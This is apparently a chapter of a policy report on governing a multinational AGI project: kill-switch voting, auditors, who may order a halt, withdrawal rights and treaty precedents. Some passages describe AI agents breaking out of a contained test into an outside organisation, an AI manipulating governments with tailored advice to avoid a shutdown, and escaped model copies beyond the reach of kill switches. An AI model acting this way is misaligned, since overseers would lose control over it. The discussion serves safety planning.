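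The plan gives every founding member's leaders access to kill switches but leaves open whether one government could use them alone. The choice depends on whether members fear an unjustified halt more than a failure to halt in time.

The table below uses invented probabilities. It assumes that each of nine founders has a 2% chance per year of trying to stop the project for a bad reason, such as a false alarm, a stolen password or an unrelated quarrel, and a 60% chance of acting in time in a real emergency.

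| Founders needed to halt | Chance of an unjustified halt in a year | Chance of a halt in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | More than 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 90% |
| 6 | Almost none | 48% |

On these numbers, requiring two or three founders to agree to a halt avoids nearly all the unjustified halts and loses little protection. Requiring six, as the plan does for decryption, would fail in about half of real emergencies. But governments do not decide independently. Five of the nine founders share intelligence, so one mistaken report could convince them all, and the United States could press several allies at once to keep the machines running.

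A single government with a shutdown switch could also use it for blackmail. In a dispute over fishing rights, for example, New Zealand might win concessions from its partners simply because it could shut down their hospitals' AI service. If the rule required three founders to act together, New Zealand would need two accomplices. But if the project were helping the United States and two allies dominate everyone else, a country that saw the danger first might not find the partners it needed in time.

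Members could require more founders to agree to larger steps. One founder might be able to pause new training runs and autonomous work for 24 hours. Three could stop the whole project, except for older models serving hospitals and power grids, and a restart could require six. A dishonest member could order one short pause after another, so the treaty should limit how often each member may order one.

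No voting rule for shutting down the AI can protect the partner states if the host removes the shutdown switch. Once the host has a private copy of the model, it might even want its partners to use their own switches, because the official machines would stop while the host's copy kept running, and the partners would lose the AI that was helping to defend their networks. Sites outside the host country should therefore be able to keep running when a halt is meant to stop a seizure.

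### Auditors inside and evaluators outside

Switches are useful only to people who learn about a plot or an accident in time. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designs a reporting system in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* for a project run by the US government alone, though much of it would suit a joint one. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time the computing power used for a model rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of worrying ones. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause.

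The reports would reach the board, an internal audit team and a risk-monitoring team at the same time, so a manager could not withhold one. The people who estimate the risks would be separate from those responsible for reducing them, so that no one judges their own work. An engineer could raise a safety concern through a dissent channel, using a representative to stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve the concern rather than just record it.

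For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that sends the same alert to several top officials at once. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical information to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A joint project could send such alerts to every founder at the same time. If the alerts went through Washington first, the other governments might learn of an American seizure only after it was over.

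Auditors in a joint project should come from several countries and keep their records in more than one country. Otherwise the host could expel or arrest them and seize everything they had found. They would be most useful against project leaders, who need access to the training systems and would leave traces there. They could do little beyond giving a warning if a government were prepared to use troops. To catch the leader of a member state abusing the AI at home, they would need to see how that government used it, which most governments would resist.

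Outside evaluators are further from the project's management and have less reason to protect it. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 30 November, Amodei asked for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

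An *embedded* evaluator works inside the developer's offices and can follow a model while staff are training it. This is more useful than a week of tests before release, because a hidden loyalty may not appear in ordinary conversations. The evaluator's independence depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they may warn outsiders without permission. In a joint project, a member with no engineers on the staff should at least be able to nominate evaluators, and all evaluators should report directly to all members.

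### When the AI acts outside its authority

AI agents have already gone beyond what their developers authorised. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside organisation, during a test that was supposed to stay contained. The agents did not try to take over a country, and people regained control. But a similar accident in a joint project could damage the systems of a member, or of a rival state, which might mistake it for a deliberate strike.

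OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Republic World reports that Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks for similar reasons. Both companies chose to wait, but a company more worried about its competitors could have gone ahead.

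On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that AI should increase human power and leave people in control. They treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also acknowledge that countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems.

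They propose raising the limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would also require a developer to show that its safeguards are good enough before crossing each new capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main test would be *monitorability*, meaning whether people can reliably follow what a model is doing. OpenAI says this has become harder as models have become more capable.

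To measure capability, the company favours *perplexity*, a simple measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and improving to one in five lowers it to 5. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, finds perplexity hard to compare across laboratories and says it misses gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI publishes because they come from its internal code.

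The proposal does not specify a number for the first threshold, a timetable, a penalty or who would enforce the limits. Altman calls it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a great deal. A joint project could supply some of those details. With one developer, comparisons between laboratories would matter less, and auditors could test each model on text the developer had never seen. The founders could set the first threshold in the treaty and require six of the nine to approve crossing it.

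The limits would protect better against a loss of control than against people trying to seize power. Altman and Brockman are concerned that even an AI that perfectly follows people's intentions might be too far beyond human understanding to control. But a small group could take over a country with a much weaker system, as long as nobody else had anything comparable.

### Why guards against plotters may not stop an AI

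Dividing keys and votes among nine governments helps prevent misuse because the governments have different interests. If an American official wants to misuse the model, a Japanese official has good reason to refuse. An AI that wanted more freedom could get around this by giving each government advice that seemed to serve that government's interests. If all nine relied on the same model to judge whether to use the kill switch, their decisions would not be independent.

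Auditors looking for bad goals that an AI developed in training also lack the advantages they have when looking for hidden loyalties, according to the LessWrong essay. A human plotter must at some point tell the AI what to do, and auditors can search those instructions. When they find the plotter, they can prosecute or dismiss him, then retrain the model with more confidence. When the AI developed the goals itself, there is no human accomplice to find, and the next version may develop the same goals for the same reasons. If the underlying problem is hard, models from every laboratory may share it, and checking one model against another would then give false reassurance.

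There are exceptions on both sides. A state's spies are harder to remove than a disloyal engineer, and some failures might affect only one laboratory. Perhaps no method for detecting hidden loyalties will keep up with more capable models, as the essay acknowledges.

A human coup could lead to a loss of control over the AI. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power with AI must trust it to do the work, and cannot easily use other people to supervise it. Plotters would have removed the human staff because they might disobey, but those staff would also have been the people most likely to notice the AI disobeying. A plotter who understood this risk might hesitate, though someone reckless enough to attempt a coup may misjudge it.

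Protection against the AI itself has to begin before it is very capable. Developers can run it on closely monitored machines, limit what it can reach, keep people in charge of research that produces its successor, and stop development when they can no longer follow its work. Divided keys and kill switches help only while the model remains on machines the project knows about, because they can't stop a copy that has escaped to someone else's computers.

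### Who may order a halt

The founders' leaders would usually be too far away to notice the beginning of an accident. Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff, as well as leaders, order an emergency pause. The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints and continue only after its staff had made a positive case that the next stage was safe. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, which matters when there is strong pressure to keep up with a rival.

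The proposed board would consist of technical experts with binding authority over new training runs and over wider permissions for AI systems. In the United States, Congress could grant that authority. A joint project has no legislature above it, so the treaty would have to grant it and require members' courts to enforce the board's decisions. Otherwise the host government could order its engineers to resume work the board had halted.

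Forethought's draft requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including when to deploy a model and what scaling policy to adopt (rules that require better safeguards for larger or more capable models). Its list of major decisions does not include pausing training. If a pause counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could order one with its 52% of the votes, while all the other members together could not. Without the kill switches, which the treaty text omits, training could continue over their objections.

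Separate powers to stop the project would serve member states better than a single one. An engineer on duty could pause a run for a few hours, the board could extend the pause until it had examined the problem, and a few founders could shut down the machines if the engineer or the board was under pressure. None of them should need the director's permission. The power to restart should belong to a larger group, because a needless delay usually does less damage than resuming too soon.

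That may not be true if a hostile state outside the project is close behind. The longer the pause, the greater the pressure on members to resume or to halt the rival by force. A project with a comfortable lead can pause for months without being overtaken, so its lead makes accidents less likely but also makes outsiders more afraid of domination.

### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), Forethought calls the overall balance very unclear but tentatively guesses that centralising Western AGI development would be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought expects that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but would also have fewer rivals to restrain it, give the rest of the world less access and have closer ties to the US government. The effect on security is uncertain because there would be fewer systems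 to protect, but each would be a more valuable target.

In his 2026 plan, MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, even though such a project would concentrate power more than regulated private companies would. Whether the project is safer than several companies depends partly on which danger is worse.

A single project looks better if the main danger is losing control of AI, provided that somebody can stop the project. Inspectors have only one set of training records to follow, and no competitor can overtake the project if it slows down. If the main danger is people seizing power, several developers look better, because their models can check one another, a plotter has to corrupt more than one developer, and a government that loses one supplier can switch to another. But with several developers, there are more places an AI could escape from, and each developer has a reason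 to neglect safety.

The members could keep part of both advantages by hiring two contractors in different countries. The companies would follow the same limits, have the same auditors, share safety research, and train separate models that checked each other. Neither company could train a larger model until both companies' models had passed the same tests, so they would have little reason to race. Forethought's plan allows for more than one company but does not require it.

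Using two contractors would cost more and slow the project, since each would need its own chips and staff. The two models might also share the same faults if the companies used similar methods. But a small member could check the first model against one that neither the first company nor the first host built, which another vote on the board would not allow it to do.

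## The right to leave

A state that doubts the votes, the switches and the auditors may still join a regime if it knows it can leave. Suppose a government sees a one-in-five chance of the regime turning against it. Membership is worth 10 if all goes well. If the regime turned hostile, the government would lose 50 if it had to stay, but only 15 if it could leave. Without an exit right, it should expect to lose 2 by joining (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50). With one, it should expect to gain 5 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15). The numbers are invented to illustrate how an exit right can persuade a cautious state to sign.

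A state's partners can leave too. Each member has less reason to close a laboratory or hand over chips if another might leave three years later. Using a model, Richardson and Stähler find in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) that the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, and that some risk of exit remains even at that level.

### How treaties set the terms

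Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that the typical agreement in a random sample from the United Nations' treaty register has a withdrawal clause. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knows of no treaty that expressly forbids leaving, but several important ones have no provision on withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to such a treaty may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Forethought's draft coalition treaty has no withdrawal article, so an ally that signed it as written might need every other member's consent to leave.

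A *notice period* is the time between a state's announcement that it will leave a treaty and the day its withdrawal takes effect. A *waiting period* bars states from leaving during a treaty's first years. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found that notice periods tend to be longer where a state could gain by breaking the rules while others kept them. Limits on AI create that incentive. Long notice may also attract members, because it protects them from a partner's sudden departure. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few such agreements exist. States also preferred the kinds of clause they had signed before, even when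 better ones were available. Diplomats may therefore copy the wording of nuclear treaties into an AI treaty without asking whether it fits.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan's notice ended it for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then extended indefinitely in 1995 | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
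| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Expired in February 2026 |
| Draft limits agreement (2025) | Unlimited | 12 months | Proposal only |

A state could leave the naval treaty without giving a reason. The other four let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The three nuclear treaties also require it to name those events, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires it to notify the UN Security Council. The other parties can dispute the explanation, but the withdrawing state makes the decision.

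Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X requires only three. He also places Japan's notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it in December 1934, less than 13 years after signing. This second error affects his argument. He would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, partly because of the naval treaty's relative success. But that treaty had an exit clause, and Japan's notice ended it on the earliest date the clause allowed.

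### North Korea's two exits

In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March. It suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, after the United States had agreed to talks and offered assurances against the threat or use of force. The following year the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and fuel oil in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The three-month notice period gave both sides time to bargain, but North Korea also learned that threatening to leave could win concessions.

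The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the IAEA. Many governments don't recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still regards North Korea as violating the treaty. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006 and kept its weapons despite the UN sanctions that followed.

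### Exit by the strong and the frightened

The United States withdrew lawfully from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty hindered protection against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not contest it. The withdrawal also helped to bring down START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II the day after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in June 2002.

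A powerful member can also change an organisation by threatening to leave. In 1975 the United States gave the International Labour Organization two years' notice that it would leave, complaining that the organisation had become too political. Helfer cites this as a threat that worked without an exit, but the United States did leave in 1977 and returned in 1980. The United States was a major funder of the organisation, just as it would be the main supplier of computing power to an American-led AI project. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* suggests that the remaining members may be more likely to reform an organisation when a powerful country leaves, but that it rarely survives if many members leave.

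In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave six months' notice that they would leave the convention banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared Russia. All five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine could not follow them, because a state at war remains bound by the convention until the fighting ends. Ukraine instead announced a suspension, which the convention does not provide for. Russia had done much the same in 2023, when it suspended its participation in New START without withdrawing. If an AI treaty barred withdrawal in wartime, its members might likewise ignore the rules when they felt most threatened.

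Slow exits can give voters and courts time to reverse a decision. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's waiting and notice periods delayed its departure until 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. The new president rejoined, and the country was out for only 107 days, as Huikuri (2023) notes. South Africa's government revoked its notice of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court in 2017 after a South African court ruled that it needed parliament's approval. An AI treaty could require proof of such approval, so that a leader could not withdraw alone to escape limits on using AI against his own people.

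Even a short absence could matter much more for AI than for climate. In 107 days, 100,000 H100 chips could do about 900 times the computation that the draft limits agreement allows for a training run. The United States left the Paris Agreement again in January 2026, and this time only the one-year notice period delayed its exit.

### When should limits end?

A member has less need to leave a limits agreement if it can see how the limits will end. Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria. *Accuracy* means a condition tracks whether AI development has become safe. *Verifiability* means members can tell when they have met the condition. *Preservation of sovereignty* means a state can still change its mind, and *precedent* means similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

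He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The order assumes that governments fear AI roughly as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared it more, they would care less about keeping their freedom. He also has a practical reason for valuing sovereignty. He assumes that members cannot switch off one another's machines, so a state with no acceptable way out may simply break the agreement. The table gives two of his ratings for each option, with a drawback:

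| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | Limits may outlast the danger |
| Fixed end date | Low | Medium | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Members may dispute whether an exit is legitimate |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | Someone could stage incidents to prolong the limits |
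| A global AI project | Medium | Low | States may never agree to create it |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Governments may disagree with the experts |
| Conditions set later | Not rated | High | The hardest question stays open |

No option rates highly on both criteria, so Finke combines several. The limits would apply for five years. A new organisation, set up at the start, would propose conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. After extraordinary events, any member could withdraw with four months' notice.

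Finke's plan is modelled on the ozone regime, in which states agreed in 1985 to study the problem and adopted binding limits two years later. Under the plan, the limits would come first and the conditions for lifting them later. This protects sovereignty well because members would see the conditions before deciding whether to accept them. But it also gives a government that wants to race a reason to reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity seems unlikely. That would make obstruction harder, but states outside the group would lose the protection for which the option was rated highly.

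### Four months' notice

Finke bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the treaty could build a data centre. In his scenario, a country that never signed, and was far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building. The members need to be free to respond before it finishes. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four, so he recommends four months. That is shorter than the notice in most of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

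Unlike the outsider in this example, a member that leaves may already have the building, the power supply and the chips. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run at the draft limits agreement's cap in under three hours, and a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days. The four months would give the other members a warning only if the leaver kept the rules until the last day. A state planning to cheat could start training before announcing its withdrawal, or never announce it.

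Members want a short notice period so that they can respond to an outsider, and a long one so that a partner cannot surprise them. No single length serves both purposes. A treaty could instead make release depend on what has happened to the leaver's chips, which would stay sealed or under continuous inspection throughout the notice period. The period would pause if inspectors lost access. If an outsider began to catch up, the members could raise the limit together without anyone leaving.

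Staggered exits also give the first member to leave a head start. If one member gives notice on 1 January and a rival does so on 15 January, the first is free to train two weeks before the second. The naval treaty avoided this because one member's notice ended the limits for all members on the same day. For AI, that rule would remove the head start, but it would also let any member end the agreement for everyone. A milder version would let other members shorten their notice periods so that they could leave on the same date as the first.

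### What a leaver may keep

Suppliers of nuclear technology have faced a similar question. American law requires nuclear cooperation agreements with states that lack recognised nuclear arsenals to include a right of return, which lets the United States demand its material and equipment back if the buyer tests a nuclear explosive or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement with India, signed in 2008, obliges the supplier to pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged all exporters to demand a right of return.

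Such a right is hard to use without the host's cooperation. Canada stopped nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, but India kept running the Canadian-supplied reactor until 2010. Britain's departure from Euratom was friendlier. Under the withdrawal agreement, Euratom gave up its ownership of the enriched uranium and plutonium in Britain's civil programme, and the material stayed where it was. Britain also took over Euratom's inspection equipment on British soil and agreed to pay for it.

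An AI project would own several things that are harder to recover than uranium:

| Asset | Can the others recover it? | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They cannot be sure, once the leaver has had a usable copy | The leaver keeps sealed older models for public services but gets no updates |
| Know-how | No | Secrecy and training limits continue for a set number of years |
| Chips | Yes, if inspectors have counted them and the host lets them go | The project buys them back, or they stay under inspection |
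| Data centre | Only the machines inside | The host keeps the building and pays for any machines it retains |
| Equity | Yes | The project refunds its value, as set by an independent assessor |

Investment treaties offer a precedent for duties that outlast membership. Helfer notes that their *survival clauses* can protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after a state leaves.

Under Forethought's draft, the project owns its models and other intellectual property, so a departing ally would have no claim to the weights. It could take its engineers home, but the treaty does not provide for a refund. With eight founders left instead of nine, a two-thirds majority would still require six, so three founders could block decryption of the model instead of four. The project would have to divide a new key among the remaining eight, and the departed ally's piece of the old key would still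 help to open any surviving copy encrypted with that key.

The same rules would do little to constrain the United States, which would host half the machines and perhaps a running model. An exit right is therefore most valuable to the member that could continue alone. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer, 2010) analyses the concessions that states make to reach agreement with a rising power. Easy exit could be one such concession, and allies who grant it should ask in return for machines and working models outside American territory.

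By contrast, the draft limits agreement makes leaving very difficult. During the 12 months' notice, a departing state must disable every cluster above 16 H100s and its equipment for making advanced chips, or move them to places the council approves. It also remains open to military strikes if it later tries to build superintelligence. These terms protect the other members from a sudden race, but they could require a country such as the Netherlands or South Korea to give up a major industry as well as its data centres. A less drastic rule would let a departing state keep monitored machines for running existing models, or pay it for the machines it surrenders.

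### Expulsion

Members may also want to remove a state that refuses to leave. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled Russia in March 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Russia remained answerable to the European Court of Human Rights for acts committed during the next six months, but its citizens lost the court's protection against later abuses.

Expulsion from a limits agreement could do more harm than good, because it would free a state that cheats from the rules. It would make more sense to suspend the state's votes and benefits but not its duties. In a joint project, expulsion could cut off a dangerous government, but a majority could also use it to take a small partner's share. The treaty can make this less tempting by giving an expelled state the same refund as one that leaves voluntarily. Neutral judges should also decide whether the state broke the rules. Forethought's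 draft has no expulsion article, though it leaves enforcement to two thirds of the votes.

### When the interim terms run out

The founders of Forethought's coalition would have five years after AGI to agree on permanent terms, or until 2045 if that came sooner. If AGI arrived in 2043, they would have only two years. The start of the period could also depend on the expert committee that rules on whether AGI has arrived. Choosing the committee's members is not on the list of major decisions, so the American majority could apparently appoint people who would be slow to declare that AGI had arrived.

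The United States is favoured if the deadline passes without a deal. If the interim rules continue, as Intelsat's did, it keeps its 52% and has little reason to hurry. If the treaty lapses instead, the other founders have no agreed right to the models.

Before signing, the United States' partners could ask for different default terms to apply if the founders missed the deadline for finishing the negotiations. The American share of the votes might fall to 40%, the cap in Intelsat's permanent agreement, and each founder might receive a working copy of the models then in use. These terms would give Washington a reason to finish on time.
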